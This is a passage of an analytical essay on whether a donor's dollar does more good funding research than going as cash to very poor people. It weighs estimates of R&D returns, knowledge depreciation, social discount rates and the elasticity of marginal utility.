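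That gain is small, but so is 1% of the government's research budget. In *May 2025 Updates*, Clancy compares it with a benchmark in which research causes all American growth of 1.8% a year, so 1% more research of every kind would add 0.018%. Government pays for about 45% of research, so it would have to spend 2.2% more to raise the total by 1%. On Dyèvre's estimate, that would add about 0.053%, nearly three times the benchmark.

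Comparing firms gives economists far more data than studying a single programme does, and it captures some spillovers. But it misses benefits that appear in distant industries or decades later, and Davidson notes that these studies usually leave out gains in poor countries.

### Swings in government budgets

Fieldhouse and Mertens study the productivity of the whole American private sector, so they don't have to trace spillovers. But Congress may raise research budgets because of something else that affects productivity, such as a recession. They therefore read the legislative history of the five agencies that pay for most federal research, looking for budget changes that had other causes.

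Clancy counts 218 large changes in research funding in Fieldhouse and Mertens's records, meaning rises of more than 5% in a year or cuts of more than 2.5%. Fieldhouse and Mertens used changes that the economy did not cause, such as the expansion of space research during the rivalry with the Soviet Union, to estimate how research affects later productivity.

Outside defence, a 1% rise in the stock of public research (past spending, less what has become obsolete) raised productivity by 0.11%. Judging by their figures, the stock is worth only about 6% of a year's output, so 1% of it is about 0.06% of output, less than the 0.11% gained each year. They estimate that a dollar added to the stock raises output by $1.40 to $2.10 a year, a social return of 140% to 210%, and their preferred figure is 171%. They found no measurable gain from defence research within fifteen years, though the estimates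 are too imprecise to rule one out.

The obvious weakness is that the data cover only one country, the United States, over about seventy years. Congress may also have learned from Sputnik that space research was about to become productive, in which case the estimate would overstate the return to research in general. Fieldhouse and Mertens try to correct for this using the share prices of innovative industries. Clancy notes that their results barely change if they use every budget change, whatever its cause. The method also leaves out any benefit to foreigners.

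The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a law to strengthen American semiconductor production, authorised large increases in public research, but Congress soon failed to fund them in full. Fieldhouse and Mertens project that full funding would have raised output by more than $40 billion in the best year alone, exceeding the cost of the extra research over a decade.

### Can 55%, 67% and 171% all be right?

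Jones and Summers put the average return on all American research at 67%, so a return of 171% on public research outside defence looks suspiciously high. Fieldhouse and Mertens use a weighted average to show how both figures could hold. Since 1947 about 54% of American research spending has been private, 26% for defence and 20% for other public research. If private research returns 55% and other public research returns 171%, the average is 67% when defence research returns just under 10%.

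Another estimate uses a Congressional Budget Office rule, which assumes that weapons development has no spillovers and that the rest of defence research, about 14% of the total, does as well as other public research. The estimated return is then 24% for defence and 71% overall.

A low return on defence research is plausible because much of the work is secret and some of it fails completely. For example, the Pentagon spent sixteen years and about $5 billion trying to shoot down missiles with lasers mounted on Boeing 747s before it gave up in 2012.

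Still, this is a weak test of the 171%. Nobody has a good separate estimate of the return on defence research, so one can assume almost any value that makes the figures add up. If other public research returned 210%, defence research would have to return −22%, which Fieldhouse and Mertens doubt. The 67% is also an average return, while the 55% and 171% are marginal returns.

These rates also leave out how long the gain lasts. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen assume that research loses 15% of its value each year as newer work replaces it, and Fieldhouse and Mertens assume 16%. In Jones and Summers's calculation the gain is permanent. Dividing each yearly return by the yearly loss plus a 5% discount rate gives the total value of one dollar, before any allowance for delay:

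| Research | Yearly return | Yearly loss of value | Total value of a dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firms, marginal | 55% | 15% | $2.80 |
| Public research outside defence, marginal | 171% | 16% | $8.10 |
| All American research, average | 67% | none | $13.30 |

All three support more research spending by a rich country, where the alternative is to leave the dollar with its own taxpayers. But the highest yearly return no longer gives the highest total.

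### Business stealing

Part of what a firm earns from research comes from customers who would otherwise have bought from a rival. Economists call this *business stealing*. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen treat it as a transfer, so they include it in the private return but not the social return. To estimate it, they attribute half of the fall in rivals' market value to lost output.

Okumura shows that the profit rivals lose to an innovator is more than a transfer, because workers move along with the customers. Suppose a worker costs $100 to employ. The worker makes goods worth $110 at a small innovating firm that sells at 10% above cost, and goods worth $140 at a large rival that sells at 40% above cost. When the innovator's success draws the worker away from the rival, the country loses $30 of output. In the typical case, lost output makes up about three-quarters of the rivals' lost profit.

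A dollar of research also costs society $1.20 in lost output, because the people and equipment it uses could have made goods that sell for an average of 20% above cost. This extra cost helps explain why most research by firms with less than 5% of their market does not pay for itself without spillovers. These firms did 40% of the research by American public companies in 2015.

The spillovers that Bloom and his co-authors estimated imply a social return 6.24 times the private return. A firm that chooses its budget well should get back about a dollar from the last dollar it spends, so society gets roughly $6.24 for a real cost of $1.20, or $5.20 per dollar.

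Okumura's estimate can't confirm that spillovers are this large, because it takes their size from the 2013 study. It also covers only the 59% of research done by the patenting firms that generate the spillovers. The argument for a subsidy is much less secure for the other 41%.

### Why Davidson's inputs give only 13%

Davidson's assumptions imply a social return of 13% a year, which he compared with this literature. In the studies he reviewed, estimates of the social return are mostly 30% to 130%, and the private return alone is 20% to 30%. Taken at face value, his figure would mean that the whole world gains less from research than the firms that pay for it. He offers three possible explanations for the discrepancy.

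He may have given research too little credit. If research caused all productivity growth and researchers never reduced one another's productivity, the social return would be 43%.

The studies' estimates may also be too high, either because they include gains that came from new equipment or because economists chose industries where research has unusually high returns.

The remaining possibility is that the two kinds of figure measure different things. A regression estimates how much output rises when the stock of research rises by 1%. If old research loses 15% of its value each year, the stock is small, so 1% of it is a modest sum and each dollar appears to add a lot of output. Davidson instead assumes that nobody forgets an idea once someone has found it. Counting all past research at full value would make the stock in the 2013 study about three times as large, which would cut the estimated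 return from 55% to 18%. David Coe and Elhanan Helpman's well-known 1995 estimate assumed a loss of only 5% a year, and the same correction lowers it from 100% to 67%.

Davidson thinks the last two explanations together could account for the whole gap. He still became somewhat more inclined to credit research with a larger share of growth.

A donor can greatly overestimate the value of research by taking a high return from a study in which knowledge wears out quickly and putting it into a model in which knowledge lasts for centuries. The table shows how much this matters. It assumes that each return holds worldwide and that incomes grow by 1.8% a year, discounts welfare at 0.2% a year, and keeps Davidson's adjustments for spread and capital.

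| Yearly return | How the gain fades | Worth of a research dollar, in average-income dollars | Break-even income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Slowly, as Davidson assumes | 38 | $270 |
| 18% | Slowly, as Davidson assumes | 12 | $800 |
| 55% | Loses 15% a year | 3.4 | $2,900 |
| 171% | Loses 16% a year | 10 | $1,000 |

Research beats cash to someone on $500 a year only in the top row, which uses mismatched assumptions. In the other three rows, the break-even income ranges from $800 to $2,900, compared with Davidson's own figure of $1,100.

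### How fast does knowledge wear out?

The Congressional Budget Office has tried to measure how quickly research loses its value to society. Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, explain that the usual depreciation rate of 16% describes how quickly research stops earning money for its owner. Society loses less, because other people keep building on the idea after the owner's profits have gone. The researchers therefore measured how quickly citations to a patent decline after their peak. The decline ranged from 4% to 12% a year, depending on the method, and they settled on an average of about 7%.

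Citations probably exaggerate how much value some ideas lose over time. An engineer who uses a transistor doesn't need to cite its inventors, though the device is as useful as ever. However, in an unpublished extension of Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates to twenty years, the productivity gain shrinks after year fifteen. This is some evidence that the gain fades, but Congress often reverses budget increases within a decade, so lower spending may explain part of the decline.

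If research loses 7% of its value each year, it would need a first-year return of about 170% to match cash given to someone on $500. Fieldhouse and Mertens's preferred estimate is 171%, but it assumes a loss of 16%. At 7%, their estimate would be lower, because a slower loss makes the research stock larger and the return on each dollar smaller. The data cover too few years to show what happens to the gain after the first couple of decades, which matters a great deal to a donor who discounts the future lightly.

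### What lowers the return on the next dollar

Budget shocks and comparisons between firms measure the marginal return to research fairly directly, but only for spending increases of the size that happened in the past. A sudden large increase could return less per dollar.

One reason is that research funding can grow faster than the number of scientists. Okumura notes that the supply of scientists and engineers responds little to higher pay, so extra funding partly bids up their wages. Campbell and colleagues estimate that 54% of federal research money outside defence pays for labour. If half of that only raised salaries, 27 cents of each dollar would buy no extra research. Those 27 cents would be a consumption transfer to people who are already well off. On Coefficient Giving's scale, a dollar is worth half a unit to someone on $100,000 a year, against 100 units to someone on $500.

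A laboratory can also use a grant to hire a scientist away from other work. If the scientist moves from a company whose research returns 55% a year to a public laboratory whose research returns 171%, the net gain is 116 cents a year for each dollar of research moved. If the scientist comes from an equally good public laboratory, there is no net gain.

The shortage of researchers should ease with time. Clancy reports that the number of new PhDs and researchers tends to rise after federal research budgets do. Fieldhouse and Mertens follow productivity for up to fifteen years, so their estimate already includes the effects of any wage rises and new recruits that followed past budget increases. This makes it a better guide for a funder who promises steady money than for one who wants results within two years.

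The next dollar also does less because it funds weaker projects, and Davidson's crowding figure of 0.75 allows for some of this. Howell's results suggest that the decline was not steep in the grant programme she studied, since firms that only just won still benefited a lot. But this is one programme, and it had many more applicants than grants. A small field with a handful of good teams would presumably run out of strong projects much sooner if its budget doubled.

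The source of the money also matters, because a new dollar can attract other funding or replace it. When the federal government spends an extra dollar on infrastructure, states and cities cut their own spending by about 15 cents. Federal research spending seems to attract other funding instead. Campbell and colleagues estimate that an extra federal dollar for non-defence research leads companies, states and local governments to spend about 25 cents more. Older studies disagreed about whether public research adds to private research, and the 25-cent estimate rests mainly on Fieldhouse and Mertens's data.

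The extra 25 cents is also a cost. Campbell and colleagues assume that Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimate already includes its effect on productivity. If so, the gain comes from $1.25 of spending, and a return of 171% per federal dollar is 137% per dollar from all sources. Fieldhouse and Mertens think their productivity measure removes the influence of private research, in which case the return is still 171%.

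None of these estimates covers a private donor's dollar. A donor who pays for a study that a government agency was about to fund mostly frees the agency's money for its next choice, so the value of the gift depends on what that choice is. If no agency would have funded the work, the gift has the work's full effect, good or bad.

### A journal for one question

Published estimates for federal research range from about $2 of benefit per dollar to $10 or more, according to the Sloan Foundation's *Call for Letters of Inquiry*. The foundation, an American charity that funds science, and Coefficient Giving are now backing a journal that aims to narrow that range, described on the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Pop-Up Journal* page.

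The question of what an extra research dollar yields has been called the "Griliches question", after Zvi Griliches, who began estimating returns to research in the 1950s. NBER planned to launch a journal devoted to this question at a meeting in Washington on 2 October 2026, and NBER's *The Rate of Return to R&D Investments* invited papers for the meeting. The journal will run for five years. It will publish replications and descriptions of new data, which most journals rarely take, and regularly updated estimates that reflect what experts agree on.

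The funders offered grants of about $250,000 each for new studies, with proposals due in April 2026. They asked for evidence on how marginal returns differ from average ones, how returns differ between agencies, and whether public research adds to private research or replaces it. They also asked how fast knowledge becomes obsolete, how ideas cross borders, and how much research is worth in fields such as health, where much of the benefit is not counted in GDP. Purely theoretical proposals were not eligible.

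Better evidence on obsolescence could do the most to settle the comparison with cash, because it bears directly on whether the 55% should be 18%. It would also help to have better evidence on what would have happened without the money, but the Federation of American Scientists says that studies rarely provide it. The Federation also finds that researchers seldom measure who receives the benefits. Even a precise estimate based only on American output would leave out most of the people whose gains a donor needs to compare with a gift of cash.

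## How much future gains should count

Even if economists agreed on how much a research dollar adds to incomes in 2030, 2060 and 2160, a donor would still have to decide how much each gain counts compared with a meal that a cash gift buys this week. The comparisons so far have used pure time preference rates of 0.2% and 1.5% a year, with no justification for either. The debate over which rate to use goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who asked in 1928 how much of its income a nation should save.

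### Two reasons to count a later dollar for less

A nation that saves a dollar consumes less now and more later. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much welfare a dollar adds at each date.

If a person consumes c this year, an extra dollar adds c^(−η) units of welfare, where η is the elasticity of marginal utility. Suppose consumption grows by a fraction g a year. Next year the person is richer, so an extra dollar adds less, by a fraction of about η × g. With 2% growth and an η of 1.5, the dollar loses about 3% of its worth. If welfare also counts for less just because it comes a year later, the dollar loses a further δ. A dollar next year is therefore worth about 1 − (δ + ηg) of a dollar today, and the yearly discount rate is

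r = δ + ηg

Economists call this the Ramsey rule, and δ is its allowance for impatience.

At 1.8% growth, a family living on $50,000 has descendants living on $100,000 after 39 years. With η at 1, a dollar is worth half as much to them as to the family today. Discounting for impatience as well lowers that value to 46 cents if δ is 0.2% and to 28 cents if δ is 1.5%.

Discounting for growth makes sense only if the descendants who receive the dollar are richer. In *Discounting and the Representative Median Agent*, Emmerling, Groom and Wettingfeld (2017) point out that average income can grow while median income stagnates. In their data, average income in the United States grew by 0.77% a year from 1979 to 2013, and median income by 0.49%. They show that at η = 1, the right g is the growth rate of median income. At η = 2 the correction is much larger, and with δ at 0.2% it cuts the US discount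 rate from about 1.7% to 0.6%.

### A gain that grows with income

Research raises incomes by a percentage, so the gain in dollars grows as people get richer. A 1% gain is worth $500 a year to someone on $50,000 and $1,000 a year to a descendant on $100,000. The dollars grow at g and the Ramsey rule discounts them at δ + ηg, so the rate for a lasting percentage gain is the difference:

δ + ηg − g = δ + (η − 1)g

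With logarithmic utility η is 1, the growth term disappears and only δ is left. Dividing 1 by the rate gives the number of years of benefit that a permanent gain is worth. With 1.8% growth:

| η | Years of benefit at δ = 0.2% | Years of benefit at δ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 67 |
| 1.25 | 154 | 51 |
| 1.5 | 91 | 42 |
| 2 | 50 | 30 |

The choice of δ matters more with η = 1, which the Stern Review of climate economics used, than with η = 2, which the economist Partha Dasgupta argued for. With η = 2, most of the discounting already comes from descendants being richer, so raising δ from 0.2% to 1.5% cuts the result by less than half.

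British health policy has used the same reasoning for years. The UK Treasury discounted most benefits at 3.5% but health at 1.5%, because a year of healthy life does not become less valuable as people get richer. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) propose using the Treasury's ordinary rate for health and raising the money value of health by about 2% a year instead, which gives almost the same answer.

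### Does welfare count for less because it comes later?

Ramsey thought not. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* he wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". (He also worked out what happens if people do it anyway.)

In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argue for a zero rate. They ask us to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra wanted a second helping of dessert. A constant positive rate could justify this, because it can give almost no weight to a death two thousand years later. At 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. Cowen and Parfit grant that future benefits are often less certain and that future people may be richer, but they think each of these should be accounted for separately. They argue that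 uncertainty does not grow by the same percentage every year, and that a richer descendant's life is worth no less.

A second group accepts this and keeps a small δ for the chance that nobody is there to benefit. The Stern Review used 0.1%, which implies a roughly 10% chance that humanity does not survive a century. Davidson uses 0.2%, which makes it 18%. Both are guesses, and the choice between them doubles or halves the value of a permanent gain. Someone who thinks extinction much less likely than this should use a lower δ, and would value research more. (That research might itself change the odds is a separate matter.)

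William Nordhaus, who built one of the first economic models of climate change, rejected this way of choosing. In his 2007 review of the Stern Review, he argued that the discount rate should match the returns people actually earn on investments. If a climate project returns 1.4% and other investments return 5.5%, the other investments would leave descendants richer, and they could use the money to repair the climate damage. He used a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2, which with 2% growth give a discount rate of 5.5%.

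Nordhaus also showed that a tiny δ can have odd-looking implications. Suppose scientists discovered a flaw in the climate that would cut the world's consumption by 0.1%, starting in 2200 and lasting forever. On Stern's assumptions, people today should give up 56% of a year's consumption to remove it. The logic is the same as for research. Discounted at 0.1% a year, a permanent loss of 0.1% is worth a whole year's consumption when it begins. Because it begins two centuries from now, it is worth 82% of a year's consumption today. Giving up 56% of this year's consumption would reduce welfare by the same amount. At a δ of 1.5%, people should give up 0.3% of a year's consumption.

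The example is less damning than it looks, because half of the benefit arrives after about the year 2900. The assumption that anyone can foresee an effect lasting that long is hard to believe, and a donor can doubt it without valuing people in 2900 any less.

Market rates are also a flawed guide, because they reflect how impatient living people are about their own lives, and people born in 2150 can't trade in today's markets. There is no single market rate either. American shares have returned about 7% a year above inflation over a century, while Jones and Summers note that 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 1% on average over the decade before they wrote. A large part of the difference is payment for risk.

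Matching the market also does not determine δ. With 2% growth, a δ of 0.1% and an η of 2.7 give the same 5.5% as Nordhaus's pair. Both pairs value a lasting percentage gain at about 29 years of benefit, because they discount it at 3.5% a year. The choice matters a great deal for cash, because a higher η makes a dollar worth more to someone on $500. A donor who takes Nordhaus's view has two reasons to prefer the transfer, since that view discounts future gains heavily and gives extra weight to cash for the poor.

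In *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999), the economist Kenneth Arrow took a position between the philosophers and the market. He found it reasonable to demand that all generations be treated alike, but he also thought people may give some priority to themselves and those close to them. Parents can spend more on their own child than on a stranger's without thinking the stranger's child matters less, and a generation might favor itself over later ones in the same way.

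This is a more attractive defence of discounting than impatience, but it supports a different pattern. If the present generation may count itself double, everyone born later gets half weight, whether they live in 2100 or 2500, whereas a constant δ gives people less weight the later they live. With a productivity gap that shrinks by 2.4% a year and no other discounting, about half of the research benefit arrives after the first thirty years. Giving that part half weight reduces the value of research by about a quarter, less than a δ of 1.5% does.

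Cowen and Parfit reply that special ties justify favouring one's children with gifts, but not harming strangers. Appealing to special ties is also harder for a donor who sends cash to a family in Rwanda, because that donor has already put a distant stranger's needs ahead of ties to family and country. The donor can still favour people alive today, but has to explain why distance in time matters when distance in space doesn't.

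### How much the choice of δ changes

The next table compares these positions with η set to 1. The last column assumes that research effort keeps growing and the productivity gap shrinks by 2.4% a year.

| Position | δ | Weight of welfare in 100 years | Years of benefit, permanent gain | Years of benefit, shrinking gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey; Cowen and Parfit | 0 | 100% | unlimited | 42 |
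| Stern | 0.1% | 90% | 1,000 | 40 |
| Davidson | 0.2% | 82% | 500 | 38 |
| UK Treasury | 0.5% | 61% | 200 | 34 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 22% | 67 | 26 |

If the gains from research fade at that rate, the disagreement over δ changes the result only from 42 years to 26. The result would have to be 146 years for research to match cash given to someone living on $500, so research falls short under any view about δ. Refusing to discount future welfare decisively strengthens the case for research only if the gains are permanent or nearly so.

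If research effort stays constant instead, the gap fades ever more slowly, but research still matches cash at $500 only if δ is as low as about 0.004% a year, which would mean a yearly chance of catastrophe of about one in 25,000. At Stern's 0.1%, research gets 79 years of benefit, little more than half of what it needs to match cash.

### What economists and philosophers answer when asked

Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed about 200 economists who had published on discounting, for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The most common answer for δ was zero and the median was 0.5%, but a minority with high answers pulled the average up to 1.1%. The economists agreed far more about the overall discount rate. The median was 2%, which about three-quarters of them could accept, often for different reasons.

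Nesje and the same colleagues later surveyed philosophers, and reported in 2023 that economists and philosophers favour similar paths for climate policy but for different reasons. This is reassuring for climate policy but less so here, because the value of a permanent gain depends on the reasons behind the discount rate. An economist who reaches a 2% rate with δ = 0 and η = 1 should give a permanent percentage gain unlimited value, while one who reaches it with δ = 2% and no allowance for growth should value it at 50 years' worth of the gain.

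Freeman and Groom reviewed the evidence for the Treasury, treated both 0 and 0.5% as plausible values of δ, and kept 0.5%. They found few good measurements of how the public weighs future welfare, so the choice relies on expert opinion.

### The objection from excessive sacrifice

If future people count fully and there are very many of them, the present generation may have to give up nearly everything. Ramsey noticed that his rule called for far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. Dasgupta showed this with numbers in his comments on the Stern Review.

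Imagine an economy in which every dollar invested returns 4% a year forever, however much people invest. If they save a share s of their income, wealth and income grow by s × 4% a year. By the Ramsey rule, they should save until the return equals δ + ηg. Solving for growth gives g = (r − δ) / η, and since g is also s × r,

optimal saving share = (r − δ) / (ηr)

With r at 4%, δ at 0.1% and η at 1, the share of income to invest is 3.9 / 4, or 97.5%. Out of an income of $100, people should consume $2.50 and invest the rest. Their consumption would grow by 3.9% a year and reach $100 again after about 95 years, so everyone alive at the start would be poor all their lives for the benefit of far richer people later.

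One reply is that η = 1 shows too little concern for this inequality. At η = 2, the optimal share saved falls to about 49%, and consumption returns to $100 after 34 years. That share is still more than double what most rich countries save, but it no longer looks absurd. Anyone who defends a near-zero δ by raising η must also accept the other consequences, including that gains to richer descendants count for less and cash to the poor counts for much more.

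The better reply, in my view, is that the 4% is unrealistic. In real economies the return falls as capital piles up, since a second tractor adds less than the first, and incomes rise partly through better technology that needs no extra saving. In the standard growth model with these two features, saving settles at

capital's share of income × (growth + depreciation) / (r + depreciation)

Suppose capital earns 35% of income, 5% of capital wears out each year and growth is 1.8% a year. If η is 1 and δ, the rate at which we discount future welfare, is 0.1%, then r, the discount rate on consumption, is 1.9% and people should save 34.5% of their income. If δ is 1.5%, they should save 28.7%. Treating generations almost equally therefore means saving about six more dollars of every hundred earned.

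Research has diminishing returns too. With the shrinking gap and a δ of 0.2%, the earlier rule for a planner puts research at about 20% of world output, nearly nine times its present share. Many people would find even that excessive.

Cowen and Parfit argue that if no generation is obliged to give up more than a certain amount, people should adopt that limit openly. They consider a discount rate a poor substitute because it gives future people less weight even when protecting them requires almost no sacrifice.

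The objection has less force for a donor than for a nation. The donor has already decided to give the dollar away, and giving it to research costs them no more than giving it as cash. The sacrifice falls on the person living on $500 a year who would have received the cash. Limits on what the present owes the future were meant to protect people from hardship, and that person has the strongest claim to protection.

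### The rates governments use

Public agencies have to choose a discount rate. Jones and Summers calculated the average return to American research at a range of discount rates, using the formula that gave their $13.30 estimate. The 3% row below uses the same formula.

| Discount rate | Benefit per research dollar | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $66.7 | Yield on long US inflation-protected bonds |
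| 2% | $33.3 | US guidance on regulation of 2023, since withdrawn |
| 3% | $22.2 | UK headline rate from 2026; lower US rate for regulation |
| 3.5% | $19.0 | UK headline rate until 2026 |
| 5% | $13.3 | Jones and Summers's main case |
| 7% | $9.5 | US federal programmes; higher US rate for regulation |
| 10% | $6.7 | US default before 1992 |

The top row is suspect. The economy grows by 1.8% a year in this calculation, so at a 1% discount rate the yearly gains grow faster than discounting shrinks them, and the sums behind the formula become infinite. As the period counted gets longer, the ratio of gains to costs approaches $37 and never reaches $66.7. The Ramsey rule points to the same ceiling. With η at 1 and no impatience, r is still 1.8%, and the formula then gives $37.

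The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets American discount rates, which have gone up and down with administrations. In April 2025, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) revoked the 2023 guidance on federal programmes and restored the 1992 version, with its base rate of 7%. Regulations come under a separate document, Circular A-4. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB withdrew the 2023 version in February 2025 and returned to the 2003 version. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* explains that the 2003 version requires agencies to show results at both 3% and 7%. The withdrawn version had specified 2%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. A gain of $100 in fifty years is worth $37 today at 2% and $3.40 at 7%.

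The British rate has moved the other way. The Treasury's old 3.5% added 1% for catastrophic risk to a Ramsey rule with 0.5% for impatience and 2% for growth, with η at 1. The rate fell to 3% after year 30 and 2.5% after year 75, as HM Treasury set out before the change. The 1% covered a mixture of risks, including the chance that a project would become obsolete, and nobody had specified how much of each. If it were all a yearly chance of catastrophe, the country would have about a one-in-three chance of lasting a century.

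Freeman and Groom recalculated the rate. They lowered expected growth to 1.5%, raised η to 1.25 and subtracted 0.5% because the possibility of a disaster makes saving more valuable. That gives 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5, or 1.875%, which they rounded to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields, their own survey and other countries' practice. They kept the extra 1%, but on the new grounds that most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well, which is when people need the money least. Projects that help in a disaster, such as preparing for a pandemic, should get 1.5% instead of 3%, so some medical research would presumably qualify too.

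The University of York (2026) reports that the government adopted the 3% headline rate in its autumn Budget and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

Freeman and Groom also recommend lower rates for distant years, because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A dollar in a hundred years is worth 37 cents today at the first rate and less than one cent at the second. The average, about 19 cents, comes almost entirely from the 1% case and corresponds to a steady rate of 1.7%, well below the 3% midpoint. Using British data back to 1830, they found that this effect lowers the rate by about 0.75 percentage points at a hundred years, a smaller reduction than the old schedule assumed. A lower distant rate raises the value of research more than that of cash, because cash has few benefits that far out.

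### Passing the test in dollars

Average research passes a cost-benefit test at every official discount rate. Even under the harshest of Jones and Summers's corrections, which counts all the new capital that goes with research as a cost, the benefit is $2.90 per dollar at 7% and $2.00 at 10%. If a treasury compares research with leaving the dollar in taxpayers' hands, the benefit only has to reach $1.

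If the gains from research stay in rich countries, a dollar of research must return $100 to do as much good as a dollar sent to someone living on $500. The formula reaches $100 only at a discount rate of 0.67%, which is below the growth rate and so outside the range where the formula is valid. Even at the $37 ceiling, research provides 37 units of welfare per dollar, compared with 100 for the transfer. Davidson's estimate of 45 units, which includes foreign gains, is also below 100.

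Official discounting marks down a dollar for a descendant because she will be richer, but it mostly doesn't apply the same reasoning to people alive now, some of whom are a hundred times poorer than others. Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to use one η both for discounting and for weighting income differences today, and complain that departments apply income weights inconsistently. At their value of 1.25, a dollar counts 2.4 times as much for a person with half the income. Those weights are meant for differences within Britain. If they were extended to a family on $500 a year, a dollar for that family would count as much as about $316 for someone on $50,000, far more than the $22.20 that research returns at the new British rate.

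## Who gains from each dollar, and what cash does in later years

Most of the comparisons so far have set η at 1 and assumed that a family spends a transfer within a year, and both assumptions favour research.

### How fast the value of a dollar falls

Economists cannot observe welfare directly. A person's choices show which option they prefer but not how much more they prefer it, so every estimate of η needs an extra assumption. In *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, Groom and Maddison (2018) used several methods with different assumptions to see whether the estimates agreed.

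One method starts from income tax. Suppose a government sets tax rates so that everyone gives up the same amount of welfare. If η is 1, equal sacrifice means that everyone pays the same percentage. A higher η means that a percentage cut hurts the rich less, so they must pay a larger share. The formula is

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

A tax system that takes 25% of a person's income, and 35% of the last pound they earn, implies an η of about 1.5. In 2005 Evans and Sezer applied this method to European Union countries and got values from 1.3 to 1.6.

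Groom and Maddison added evidence on spending, insurance and life satisfaction:

| Evidence from Britain | Estimate of η | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, weighted by number of taxpayers | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Tax schedules since 1948 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| How spending responds to interest rates | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Demand for food | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Demand for insurance | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Surveys of life satisfaction | 1.3 | 0.2 |

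Groom and Maddison's combined estimate is 1.53, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.44 to 1.61. That interval overstates how certain the estimate is. They give precise estimates more weight, so about 85% of the combined figure comes from the first row. The standard error in that row is small because the tax data fit the formula closely, but a close fit doesn't show that governments aim for equal sacrifice. Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting*, point out that politicians also worry about incentives to work and about interest groups. Still, dropping the first row only raises the estimate to 1.60.

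Acland and Greenberg pooled 158 American and British studies and estimated η at 1.61, with an interval of 1.18 to 2.05. Most of those studies infer η from how households move spending between years when interest rates change, a method that assumes people can borrow freely. They warn that the result may not hold in other countries.

Some evidence points to a lower η. The amount people will pay to reduce their risk of death rises by about 0.6% for each 1% rise in income, and in one theoretical model η cannot be higher than that figure. Acland and Greenberg reject the model because it treats the fear of dying as a calculation about wealth. In the survey of discounting experts by Drupp and his colleagues, the mean answer for η was 1.3 and the median was 1.

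For rich countries, then, 1.5 has better support than 1. The table gives the worth of a dollar to the very poor at each value:

| η | Worth of a dollar at $500 a year, in average-income dollars |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 36 |
| 1.5 | 89 |
| 1.6 | 121 |
| 2 | 400 |

At η = 1.5, a dollar to someone on $500 a year is worth 1,000 of Coefficient Giving's units, which equals its current bar. A healthy year of life counts as 100,000 units, so it would be worth only $100 to that person, or about ten weeks' income. Few people would make that trade. A funder who raised η would therefore also have to raise the value it puts on poor people's health, and the bar would rise as a result.

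### The choice of yardstick

One reader reworked Davidson's model to test the effect of a steeper curve. The reader first removed the adjustments that apply only to R&D, so the result describes spending that raises productivity in general. With η at 1, the result was 169 units per dollar, compared with Davidson's 45 for research.

In the first version of the calculation, raising η to 1.5 cut the value by 90%. Alexander Berger then spotted that the spreadsheet mistakenly applied η = 1.5 to the gains from growth but still used logarithmic utility for the cash dollar. With η = 1.5 for both, the value falls from 169 to 130, or by about a quarter. It falls because the people who gain from growth are richer than people today, and at η = 1.5 a 1% rise in income is worth only 71% as much to someone with twice the income.

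However, that quarter depends on who receives the comparison dollar. The calculation appears to measure growth against a dollar given to someone with the world average income, then multiply by five to convert to units. Five is correct only when η is 1; when η is 1.5, a dollar at $10,000 is worth 11 times as much as a dollar at $50,000. The table converts the result into dollars given to people at three income levels.

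| Income of the person who gets the cash | Cash dollars that match one dollar spent on growth, η = 1 | η = 1.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 169 | 291 | up 72% |
| $10,000 | 34 | 26 | down 23% |
| $500 | 1.7 | 0.29 | down 83% |

A steeper curve strengthens the case for growth over giving cash to Americans, but it eliminates growth's lead over giving cash to the very poor. "A 25% cut" is accurate only for someone near the world average.

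The calculation also assumes that everyone who gains from growth has the average income. This makes no difference at η = 1, but at η = 1.5 a 1% rise in income is worth 4.5 times as much to someone on $500 as to someone on $10,000. If a tenth of the world lives on $500 and everyone else has the same higher income, with an overall average of $10,000, the gains are worth about 30% more than in the model. This roughly cancels the 23% fall.

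On these assumptions, Davidson's research dollar is still worth about nine average-income dollars when η is 1.5, while a dollar of cash to someone with an income of $500 is worth 89. Cash's lead over research grows from about two to one to about ten to one, and the break-even income rises from $1,100 to about $2,300. This already assumes that research raises the poorest people's incomes by the same percentage as everyone else's.

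### Who gets the growth?

Economic growth often misses large groups even within a rich country. Suppose one person has an income of $20,000 and another has $180,000, and their total income grows by 1%, or $2,000. If they share the gain in proportion to their incomes, each gets a 1% rise. If the richer person gets all of it, their percentage gains average only 0.56%, so under logarithmic utility the growth does 44% less good.

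The reader who reworked Davidson's model also made this adjustment, using data from Blanchet, Saez and Zucman on how American income growth since 1976 was divided between income groups. With η kept at 1, the value of growth fell by 36%, from 169 units to 108. Emmerling and his colleagues used American figures with the same proportional gap, in which median income grew 36% more slowly than average income. A 36% cut to Davidson's estimate for research would leave 29 units and a break-even income of about $1,700.

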